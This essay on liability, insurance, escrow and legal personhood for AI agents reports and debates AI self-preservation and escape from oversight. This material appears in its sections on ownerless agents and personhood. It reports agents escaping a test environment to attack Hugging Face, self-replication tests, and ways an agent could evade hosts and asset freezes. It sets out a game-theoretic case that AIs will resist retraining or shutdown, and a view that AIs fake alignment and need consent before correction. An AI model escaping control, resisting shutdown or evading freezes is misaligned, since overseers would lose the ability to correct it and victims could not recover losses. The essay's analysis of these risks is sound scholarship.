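Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, but they can collect more. Shared defects are a harder problem because they prevent insurers from spreading the risk. Suppose an insurer covers the twenty selling agents for $1 million each, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing that loss in a year. The insurer's expected payout is $400,000 a year. If the failures are independent, $3 million is enough to pay a year's claims in all but about six years in 10,000. If all the failures come from one shared defect, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 2 percent chance each year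 of having to pay $20 million.

Adding more customers makes the second case worse if they use the same model. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI vision system passes a whole run of defective products, and one error leads to thousands of identical claims. According to Claims Journal, parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Those exclusions would leave victims without cover for the kind of failure that Zucca considers most important.

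Insurers could instead limit how many customers they cover whose agents use the same model, or cap the total they pay for one event. They would still have to find out which model each customer's agents use, and a business may not know which models its suppliers use. A government could pay for losses above a high threshold, as the United States does for terrorism insurance, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that developers could reduce.

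Some companies are trying to make care easier to observe. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe its customers' care can reward it with lower premiums. Ordinary security checks may not be enough for this. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so the figure needs independent support.

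### Bonds and escrow

A bond or an escrow account can protect the retailer's deposit even if no liability insurer will cover it. With a surety bond, a third party pays claimants up to a fixed amount and can then recover the money from the business. Werbach would require such a bond at the highest level of the proposed registry for AI agents. The plan also uses limited liability to attract businesses to the registry and veil piercing to deal with abuse. The registry's data would help insurers set prices.

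A fixed bond can run out. If Seller B posts $25,000 and takes forty deposits of $20,000 before anyone complains, the buyers receive $625 each. Inflation can also make a bond inadequate. New York set its $5,000 limit for taxis in 1932 and had not raised it by 1958. A better rule would tie the bond to the total deposits a seller holds, although someone would then have to monitor that total.

With escrow, a neutral firm holds the buyer's $20,000 and releases it when the chairs arrive. Every buyer's deposit is separate, so forty buyers are as well protected as one. As long as the escrow firm is trustworthy, it would no longer matter to the retailer that Seller B lacks assets or that Seller C has no known owner.

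The seller may object that it needs the deposit to buy wood. The parties also need an inspector or a procedure for disputes, because a smart contract can release the money when it receives a message that the chairs have arrived, but it cannot detect that 200 of them are broken. If the escrow firm charges 1 percent, the retailer pays $200 to protect its $20,000, much less than tracing the money afterwards would cost. Escrow does not help the warehouse company, because it was never going to make a payment that a third party could hold.

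## Agents that no one owns

The retailer did not use escrow, so its $20,000 went straight to Seller C's wallet. Seller C is an ownerless agent, an AI agent that keeps operating although no identifiable person owns it or answers for it. Such an agent could trade outside the law's reach only if all four of these conditions were true: it could pay for its own computing, no person could move its money, no person was legally responsible for it, and nobody could stop it or seize its assets. If it cannot pay for its own computing, for example, someone else is paying, and a claimant can look for that person.

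### Paying its own bills

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out a break-even test. An agent funds itself if, over some period:

expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose Seller C spends $500 a month on its model, $150 on tools, $200 on servers, $50 on fees and $100 on repeating failed work, for a total of $1,000. If it earned a 5 percent commission by matching buyers with furniture factories, it would have to arrange $20,000 of sales a month to break even. Even if it averaged that much, one bad month could empty a small wallet.

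If Seller C keeps the retailer's deposit and delivers nothing, that one payment covers 20 months of its costs. The test does not count tax or damages, which an agent that nobody can sue does not pay. Dishonesty therefore makes it easier for an agent to cover its costs, and so does a generous donor.

There is little evidence yet of agents supporting themselves honestly. The shop agent Luna lost money. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce and trade without being told to, but they did so in environments built by the researchers, with no real customers who could take their business elsewhere. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a project called Conway, whose agents must earn enough to keep running or stop. This rule does not show that any agent has made a profit, because an agent that spent $500 from its founder and then stopped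 would also have followed it.

The best-known "autonomous" agents have been carrying out human instructions, as robotwave argued in *Much Ado About Autonomy*. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which robotwave regards as entertainment. On this view, what people call autonomy is usually a long stretch of unwatched work. Manfred, the agent that supposedly formed its own company in Ohio, also needed a human taxpayer for its tax form. But models are getting cheaper and more capable, so lawmakers should not count on ownerless agents running out of money.

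### Money that no person can move

Anyone who has a wallet's keys can move its money. Even if an AI agent has them, whoever created the wallet may have kept a copy, and the blockchain would look the same until that person used it. A founder could announce that an agent was independent and quietly collect its profits. Some hardware can hide keys even from the person who runs the machine, so a wallet that no person can empty is technically possible.

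People may still be able to freeze the money. In August 2022, the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and the stablecoin issuer Circle then froze about $75,000 at the service's addresses. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so an agent could avoid a freeze by quickly converting its stablecoins into either one. It would then hold money that can lose a tenth of its value in a day, while most of its suppliers charge in dollars.

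### Whether anyone answers for it

A claimant may be unable to find an agent's owner even though one exists. If someone launched Seller C and still collects its income, the retailer has an ordinary claim against a person who is hiding. If that person has died, the software and the wallet belong to the estate and then to the heirs, who may never have heard of them. If there are no heirs, the property generally passes to the state. In England, the assets of a dissolved company go to the Crown, which can refuse them.

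Fagan discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's example of an AI agent that creates another agent nobody asked for. Cowen suggests that nobody owns the new agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that keeps paying for its servers for years after its owner dies and then causes harm. They add that an agent might run on open-source code from developers around the world, which would make it hard to blame any one developer.

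An owner who loses control of an agent still owns it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped OpenAI's test environment, but they still belonged to OpenAI, so California could identify the company as the one to sue. No court appears to have found in 2025 or 2026 that an AI agent had no person behind it.

### Where the law can act

An agent with plenty of money still depends on a particular host or on accounts that require someone's identity, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent*. If the host shuts down the server, the agent stops. Other companies can also deny it service or freeze its money.

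| Who can act | What they can do | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing host | Shut down the server and hand over the customer's records | Another copy runs elsewhere |
| Model provider | Close the account that uses the model | The agent switches to an open model |
| Marketplace | Remove the seller and warn its buyers | The agent deals with buyers directly |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze tokens at an address | The agent has already spent or converted them |
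| Exchange | Freeze an account and identify its holder | The agent never uses a regulated exchange |

Courts have some power over these companies. The Ooki DAO order, for example, covered the platform's web host. Making such companies pay for the harm is much harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering terrorists the same services as everyone else. The retailer could probably get Seller C's host to produce its records, but could not recover the deposit from it without evidence that the host had done more than rent out a server.

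These controls also depend on how quickly they are applied. An agent can move $20,000 in seconds, while a buyer may not notice missing chairs for three weeks. Faster freezes would help but would also let a competitor shut down an honest seller with a false complaint. A court could reduce that risk by ordering a freeze of a few days and requiring the complainant to justify a longer one.

An agent that could copy itself onto other people's devices would escape most of the controls on computing. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman thought that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Reuters reported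 that stronger models had already replicated from start to finish in Anthropic's tests, which were simplified and left out some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

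The critics may be right about those experiments, but progress since 2025 makes it unwise to rely on hosts alone. Even an agent spread across thousands of devices would need customers, and their payments might pass through an issuer or exchange that a court can reach.

### *Van Loon* and the program nobody could unplug

Tornado Cash has already been a test of how American law treats software that nobody controls. Its users deposit cryptocurrency into a shared pool and receive a secret code, which they can later use to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If a hundred people each deposit 100 ether, an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the pool programs. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash two years later because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

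Six users sued the Treasury Department. The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so the judges had to decide whether the pool programs were property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court held that they were not. Property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, so even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after the sanctions.

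The Treasury replied that its regulations also count contracts and services as property. But a contract needs at least two parties, and Willett reasoned that someone who uses an unchangeable program has "no party with which to contract". The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine's owner can restock or unplug it, whereas nobody could shut down the programs. He held that the programs were not services either, because they were tools that people used to provide a service. Willett accepted that the result left some dangerous technology outside the sanctions law and said Congress would have to change the law.

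On 21 March 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. It described this as its own choice (Mondaq, *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). The users accused the government of avoiding a judgment so that it could impose the sanctions again. On 28 April the trial judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful (MLex, 2025, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*) and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them (Keely, 2025, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*).

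The people involved had less protection than the code. The Treasury kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on its sanctions list. In August 2025 a jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. An appeals court has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

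*Van Loon* would give Seller C little protection. Willett treated programs that someone can still change or disconnect differently. An AI agent on a rented server is closer to the vending machine, because the host can turn it off. A person can own the tokens in the agent's wallet, even if no one can own the program that moves them. Willett was also interpreting sanctions law, which does not govern a private claim for $20,000.

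If nobody controls Seller C, a court might find that there was no contract because there was no second party. The retailer could then ask for its deposit back because it received nothing in return, but not for the extra cost of buying chairs elsewhere.

### Suing the agent or its money

Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and let claimants sue the ship itself. If the owners do not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Courts developed it because ships can cause enormous harm while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a judgment against an AI agent could let a court seize its operating money or "arrest" its software.

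Seizing the software would achieve much less than seizing a ship. A ship is in one port at a time and may be worth millions, while an agent can have fifty copies, and nobody will pay much for one if it runs on a free open model. Shipowners also tend to appear in court because they want the ship back, but there may be nobody to appear for an ownerless agent. The court could still stop the seized copy and search its records for the person who started it.

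Money is a better target, and courts already allow similar cases. In 2022, a New York court heard a claim by LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had lost about $8 million to hackers. The defendants were unknown people and nearly $1.3 million in stablecoins. The court let LCX deliver its papers by sending the wallet a token that contained a link, and it ordered the organisation behind the stablecoin to block the address. In October 2025, federal prosecutors filed a forfeiture case against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They could do so because the government already controlled the coins; a court order alone cannot move bitcoin if nobody will hand over the keys.

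A claimant who sues only a thing can recover no more than that thing is worth. If Seller C's wallet held $6,000 and forty buyers had each lost $20,000, an equal division would give each buyer $150.

### Finding a new owner

Fagan would rather give ownerless agents an owner than make them defendants, partly because of tax. If nobody can trace the owner of a program that prepares tax returns, the program's income may go untaxed, and it can undercut competitors that pay tax. People would then have a reason to hide or give up ownership while still benefiting from the software.

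Fagan applies the rule of accession to an agent traceable to its creator. Under this rule, the owner of a thing owns whatever it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The creator would own the agent's output and income and owe tax on them. Under accession, the agent that nobody asked for in Cowen's example would belong to the owner of the agent that created it.

If nobody can trace the creator, ownership would depend on where the agent runs. An agent on a server that only one person or company uses would belong to that user. An agent on shared cloud servers would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. If an agent was harmful or worth too little for anyone to want it, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing it.

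Both rules need limits. An agent might have broken into the device it runs on, and a family should not become the owner of a criminal's software because the software copied itself onto their television box. A reward for taking custody could also encourage people to break into agents that do have owners. A court could require public notice and a waiting period before declaring an agent ownerless, as many places do for lost property.

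The new owner's liability for old debts would matter most to the retailer. If anyone who captured Seller C had to repay every deposit, nobody would want to capture it. If the captor owed nothing, they could keep the retailer's money. Under a better rule, the captor would pay existing claims out of the wallet and keep the rest. With $30,000 in the wallet and only the retailer's claim, the retailer would recover its $20,000 and the captor would keep $10,000. With $6,000, the retailer would take all of it, so the capture would be worthwhile only if someone paid the captor a bounty.

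### Making whoever released it pay

Someone who releases an agent with money and no means of stopping it can be negligent at that moment, whatever happens to ownership later. If giving up control also ended liability, anyone could escape liability for a dangerous agent by giving up control just before it caused harm. Seller C's founder should therefore not be able to use the deletion of their copy of the keys as a defense. The deletion would be evidence against them, because it removed a way to stop the theft.

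The retailer would still have to overcome the rule that negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, and would have to show that the founder could have foreseen the theft. Blycha and colleagues call it an open question whether the law should impose strict liability on deployers, including those responsible for an agent that directs a swarm of others. They warn that deployers with no practical way to manage or insure the risk would avoid using agents.

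That objection applies well to a company that supervises its buying agent and can turn it off, but only weakly to someone who deliberately releases an agent that nobody can recall, because few useful businesses need to do that. A legislature could limit strict liability to such releases and also require hosts to stop an agent's server unless a person renews the account each year. The agent that outlived its owner would then stop within a year if nobody took it over.

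Holding the founder liable cannot help victims much if the founder is dead, penniless or impossible to find. An estate that has already paid the heirs may have nothing left for someone harmed ten years later.

### Legal bodies and closed doors

Seán Boddy and colleagues' proposal, modelled on medieval England's rules about dogs and wolves, combines identification with a new legal status, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). It sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely an owner controls them, from a safe Pomeranian with an owner to a dangerous wolf without one. An agent with a principal would carry a "digital collar" identifying the principal and describing what the agent could do. An agent without a principal could gain a legal identity by incorporating, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use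 the open network.

If Seller C incorporated and had to keep $25,000 available for claims, the retailer would have a company to sue and money to claim against. Boddy and colleagues think wild agents might choose to do this to gain network access. An agent that earned a steady commission might, since each month without customers would cost it money, but one that survived by stealing deposits would gain more from fake identification. The proposal also depends on someone controlling access, and no single party controls access to the whole internet.

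Individual marketplaces, hosts and payment firms could refuse agents unless a registered person is responsible for them, as Blycha and colleagues recommend. Technical standards are not ready to support this everywhere. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI were final.

Refused agents could still trade with each other. If one ownerless agent cheated another, nobody could bring or defend a case, and perhaps no person would have lost anything. Such a market would in a sense be outside the law, but the agents would still need electricity and computers, and anything they stole or damaged would belong to someone who could sue or call the police.

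### What the retailer could recover

Suppose the retailer looks at the blockchain after three weeks and finds that Seller C has spent $14,000 of the deposit on computing and still has $6,000 in stablecoins. The retailer should first ask a court to order the issuer to freeze the $6,000. It could then argue that those tokens came from its payment and should be returned to it. If the court agreed, the retailer would get the full $6,000 instead of a $150 share, and the other 39 buyers, whose money had already been spent, would get none of it.

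The computing firm could normally keep the $14,000, because it supplied a real service without knowing about the theft. The firm's customer records might be worth more to the retailer than the frozen tokens, because if they identified a living person who ran Seller C for profit, that person would owe the full $20,000. If the records led to a stolen identity, the retailer would probably be left with $6,000, less its lawyers' fees.

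Few buyers would sue alone for that. Prosecutors could act for all forty at once, seize whatever remained and return it to the buyers. Prosecutors are more likely to do this for $800,000 of stolen deposits than for one missing order of chairs.

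## Arguments for and against making AI agents legal persons

If Seller C were a legal person, the retailer could sue the agent instead of searching for whoever launched it. This would be a bigger change than the bills in Delaware and Argentina propose. They would let an AI agent run a company, but the company would be the legal person.

### Someone to sue

Supporters of personhood argue that when an AI system causes harm and no human is at fault, the victim still deserves compensation and the system itself should owe it. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, calls these cases responsibility gaps. When a self-driving car crashes, for example, the manufacturer did not program the particular decision that caused the crash, and the operator was not in control.

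But the gap exists only where the victim has to prove fault. A legislature could make the company that deploys the system strictly liable, which would give the victim a defendant without creating a new kind of legal person. An AI defendant would also need assets in its own name that a court could seize, as Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh accept in a passage Brensing quotes.

An AI agent that is a legal person can pay claims only if it has assets, and someone has to supply them. A legislature could make every deployer give its agent $25,000 for this purpose, or it could require the deployer to carry $25,000 of insurance and let victims sue the deployer. With insurance, victims would have the same $25,000 available and could also claim against the deployer's other property. Personhood would add most for an agent with no deployer, but then nobody would be there to provide the $25,000. If such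 an agent has earned money, a court may be able to seize its wallet as property without making the agent a legal person, as courts already do with stolen cryptocurrency.

### Whether penalties would deter an agent

A second argument, which the A-corp also relies on, is that an agent with its own goals would obey the law to avoid losing the money and computing power it needs, even if it felt nothing. For instance, Alexander and Caviola (2026) suggest that a judge could bar an agent from buying computing power. They compare this with fining a company, which is not conscious either, but note that a fine works on a company through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An AI agent would have to respond directly to the loss.

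Brakel replies that nobody knows whether taking an AI system's money works like fining a person, or whether threatening to switch it off works like threatening prison. Copying makes agents harder to deter. Deleting one copy of a selling agent barely hinders its goal if 99 others keep pursuing it, and a one-year trading ban does little if a new copy can start trading under another name. Copying weakens fines less because an agent cannot copy its money. If the 100 copies share $50,000 for computing and a court takes $20,000, all of them have less to spend.

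Even a fine deters an agent only if the agent controls the money, cares what it could buy later and foresees the penalty. Luna, the agent that lost track of its own attendance policy while running a shop, might not have foreseen a penalty. Alexander and Caviola say it is still unclear how legal incentives would affect an AI system, and they doubt that today's language models should become legal persons. The deterrence argument may become stronger as agents improve, but for now it justifies experiments rather than a change in the law.

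### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped design the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that giving AI systems some rights would protect humans from catastrophe. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than a furniture seller's agent. These systems have goals that partly conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and are too strong for humans to control reliably but too weak to win a fight against us without losses.

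Under current law, an AI agent is its developer's property. If it pursues a goal of its own, the developer will want to retrain it or shut it down, and the agent will have an incentive to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Retraining the agent or shutting it down counts as an attack by the human side.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
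|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes everything that survives, that fighting destroys some of what there is to take, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war both sides start destroys the most.

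In this game, threatening the AI with legal penalties achieves nothing, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans could make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would then do better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to divide, because humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves. The AI would also have reason to suspect that humans would withdraw the right later, since honouring it costs them money.

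Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Both then have a selfish reason to keep the peace, and humans have a selfish reason to keep respecting the AI's rights.

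That result holds only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Both sides would then have to value a gain a year away at more than 80 percent of the same gain today if they trade daily, or more than 99 percent if they trade monthly. The condition would be easier to meet if the trades were more valuable, and harder if there were a growing chance that the AI would soon stop needing humans.

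The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much the two sides earned before the attack. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits and might seize the other side's. Even if both sides do best by trading, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so each has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

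The AI must also keep wanting something from humans. Salib and Goldstein think it might, even if it becomes better than humans at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable time, so she saves money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, a very capable AI might pay humans to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable. This reasoning fails if the AI runs short of something that humans need to survive, such as energy, because keeping its workers alive could then cost more than their work is worth.

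The most serious objection is that an AI with property rights could buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not increasing its power to harm humans. They add that there would be a conflict without rights anyway, so in most cases rights at worst delay it. This second argument depends on the model's prediction that conflict is nearly certain. Anyone who thinks that developers can keep such systems under control, or that governments can stop companies from building them, would see the rights as an unnecessary risk.

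Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks in an experiment were more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the general idea, but neither side in them could copy itself or expect to outgrow its need for the other.

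The argument does not support making Seller C a legal person now. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems weak enough for people to turn off at once, although OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until days later, according to California's complaint. The argument also requires that the AI can keep what it earns, but the human-controlled owner of a Delaware AIC could withdraw any profits above the required capital.

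### Granting some rights and not others

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and others owed to it, which a society can divide up to solve particular problems. In their view, lawmakers can do this without first discovering what an AI system is. They borrow the approach from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, where someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise make contracts and face penalties without having the right to vote.

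Their second requirement is an address, meaning a lasting name or identifier through which others can find the entity and hold it to its obligations. A company has a registration and an office, and an agent might have an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity. Without an address, Seller C's obligations could not help the retailer. The bundle could be quite different for another kind of system. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades with an AI trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages, and that wants the law to protect the AI. Such an AI might need protection from deletion but no power to trade.

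Most objections to AI personhood concern particular rights, so lawmakers could avoid them by granting AI agents personhood without those rights. Millions of copies of one model, for example, could outvote humans only if they had the right to vote. But it is hard to keep the set of rights small once it exists. American courts, for instance, have extended free speech rights to companies.

A right to continued existence would be the hardest right to limit. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that AI systems will fake agreement with human values as long as humans deny them rights, and that they need protection from any interference without their consent. Taken literally, this would mean that if a furniture company's selling agent invented stock figures, the company could not correct the agent without its agreement.

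In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) try to separate the right to exist from a right to keep running. They argue that, under ordinary American principles for balancing rights, the law could require a switch that suspends a dangerous system while preserving its model and state, even if the system had the same fundamental rights as a human. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension is a good answer for a system on its developer's own servers, but it would help less with an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, because every copy would have to be suspended. It could also be too slow if courts had to hold a hearing before each suspension, although the law often allows an emergency measure first and a hearing afterwards.

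### Protecting the companies that profit

Critics of personhood worry that companies would use it to avoid liability. A firm could create an AI person, let it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when something went wrong. Brakel adds that armed forces might try to blame war crimes on AI weapons in the same way.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, describe robot rights as a smoke screen that could protect today's AI companies from accountability. They also argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. The two claims are independent, so someone who thinks a machine could have rights might still expect companies to be the main beneficiaries.

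Companies have already invoked free speech when sued over their chatbots. Character.AI, sued over a teenager's suicide, told a Florida court that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words (Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The judge did not accept the argument at that stage. OpenAI also raised free speech in its answer to a lawsuit by another teenager's parents, and pleaded that it offers ChatGPT "as is". If chatbots had speech rights of their own, their makers could try invoking those rights too.

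The best reply is that a legislature could make the agent liable while keeping its deployer liable too. The retailer could then sue both, and the deployer would gain no protection from the agent's personhood. That would meet the objection, but it would also remove much of the commercial demand for AI persons, since many businesses want a separate entity to limit their liability.

Su and Teo (2026) argue in *Can AI Agents have Rights?* that rights for agents could counterbalance the power that a few companies hold over AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Birhane and colleagues argue. A shopping agent, for instance, might have a right to refuse when its developer tells it to steer buyers towards a partner's store. But a duty on the developer not to give that instruction would also protect buyers, and buyers or a regulator could enforce it. Someone independent of the developer would have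 to enforce an agent's right on the agent's behalf.

### Wealth, lobbying and votes

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with no people in them could become the most successful in the world, and could lobby politicians and sue people. Argentina's President Milei disputes this on several grounds in a reply published by his office.

Harari compared such firms to the Dutch East India Company, which burned the town of Jayakarta in 1619. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given that company an army, territory to govern and the power to make treaties, which an ordinary company does not have. This correction is fair, but Harari's worry about lobbying does not depend on armies, since many ordinary companies influence laws.

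Milei also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, leading to more and smaller competing firms. Even if that is right, the number of firms does not show who controls them, because one person could own a thousand AI-run companies, and companies with different owners could all rely on the same model.

Milei's sharpest point is that Harari contradicts himself about punishment. Harari says that an AI may be reckless because nobody can jail it, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei thinks that an AI with so much to lose would stay within the law. But Harari's two claims are consistent. An agent with $50,000 and steady customers has a good reason not to steal a deposit, because a lawsuit could ruin it. An agent with $1,000 left and a $1,000 bill due tomorrow will go bankrupt if it stays honest, so the threat of bankruptcy gives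 it a reason to take the deposit.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) presents the fullest case against personhood. It distinguishes the personhood that humans have by nature from the kind that the law gives companies for convenience. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which also published Brakel's essay, so the two works are not independent.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a single, lasting subject that can have good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. Even if the networks were conscious, in their view it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because an advanced system works as a swarm with no clear subject. This is a reasonable doubt about giving current systems human rights, though scientists disagree about what consciousness requires. But an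 agent doesn't need to be conscious to own $25,000 and pay its debts, so the doubt is irrelevant to whether it should be able to do so.

Opponents of company-style personhood argue that it would lead to further rights for AI systems, because people see these systems as human much more readily than they do companies, and the systems can argue for more rights themselves. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, warns that AI-run companies would be a shortcut, because the AI would inherit the rights that companies have gained over several hundred years, including the right to spend money on elections.

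The company would hold those rights and the AI would only direct their use, but the advertisements would affect a candidate in the same way. The slippery-slope concern therefore looks justified for political spending, because an AI-run company would have the right to spend from its first day unless the law excluded it. A state could try to create a form of company with no power to spend on elections, but opponents would probably challenge this under the First Amendment. AI-run companies look less likely to gain the vote, because few places let companies vote in public elections. However, some Delaware towns let companies that own property there vote in municipal elections, so an AI-run company might gain a vote in those towns unless the law excluded it.

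Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that governments register the systems, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them rights would wrong nobody. Human control and registration would help the retailer whatever one thinks about consciousness. Verifying that a network is qualiaphobic would be hard without an accepted theory of consciousness.

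### Duties and reputations without personhood

An agent could have legal duties without rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design agents to obey the law, and that the law treat these agents as "legal actors". Such an agent would have to refuse an unlawful instruction, as a soldier must refuse to carry out a massacre. Brensing sees this proposal as part of a shift towards governing agents directly, as well as the people behind them.

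In the warehouse case, a law-following buying agent would not have used the leaked password, even if that was the quickest way to check the stock. The proposal does not require the agent to own anything or fear a fine, so copying the agent does not weaken it as long as every copy also refuses to break in.

The legal duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for AI agents have other limits. An agent can apply a ban on using other people's passwords more easily than it can decide whether a price is unfair or a precaution reasonable. A criminal could also use an open model that someone had trained to ignore the law. And if a law-following agent breaks the law anyway, the victim still needs a person or company to pay. These duties therefore work best alongside liability for developers and deployers, which would give them a reason to build and buy agents that refuse to break the law.

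The law professor Wulf Kaal focuses instead on reputation, which an agent could lose without being a legal person. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), an agent with a good reputation may avoid misconduct to keep it. Suppose a selling agent's record will bring in an extra $48,000 over the next two years because buyers trust it. If the agent steals a $20,000 deposit and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and losing its record, its expected loss is $24,000, so it would make more by being honest. If the chance is 25 percent, the expected loss is only $12,000, which is less than the deposit, so stealing is more profitable.

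Kaal also considers the risk that someone destroys a good record by mistake or for their own benefit. In the example, if an honest agent had a 50 percent chance of losing its record this way, the record would be worth only $24,000 to it. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost of theft would then fall to $12,000. Protecting honest agents' records could therefore protect their customers too. By the same reasoning, an agent has less reason to resist a temporary shutdown if it will get its record back, but an indefinite shutdown weakens its incentive to comply and can give it a reason to resist.

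This approach needs a record that an agent cannot buy, forge or escape by starting again under a new name. It also works only for an agent that plans to stay in business. But marketplaces could adopt it without new legislation, and a buyer could refuse to pay in advance when an agent has no record, as with any unknown seller.

Brensing would use company law for the same purpose. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company controlled by humans would own it and remain ultimately liable. Humans could reverse the arrangement if it went wrong. Brensing calls this limited legal personhood and reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is in development. However, the legal person would be the operating company, so the plan needs no new legal status for AI. Victims would be better off than with Seller B only if the holding company had money and was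 liable for more than it had invested.

### From "electronic persons" to bans

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. It listed this as a long-term option, along with other options such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics protested in an open letter. They wrote that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that no existing legal model fitted it, because companies and trusts have humans who direct them.

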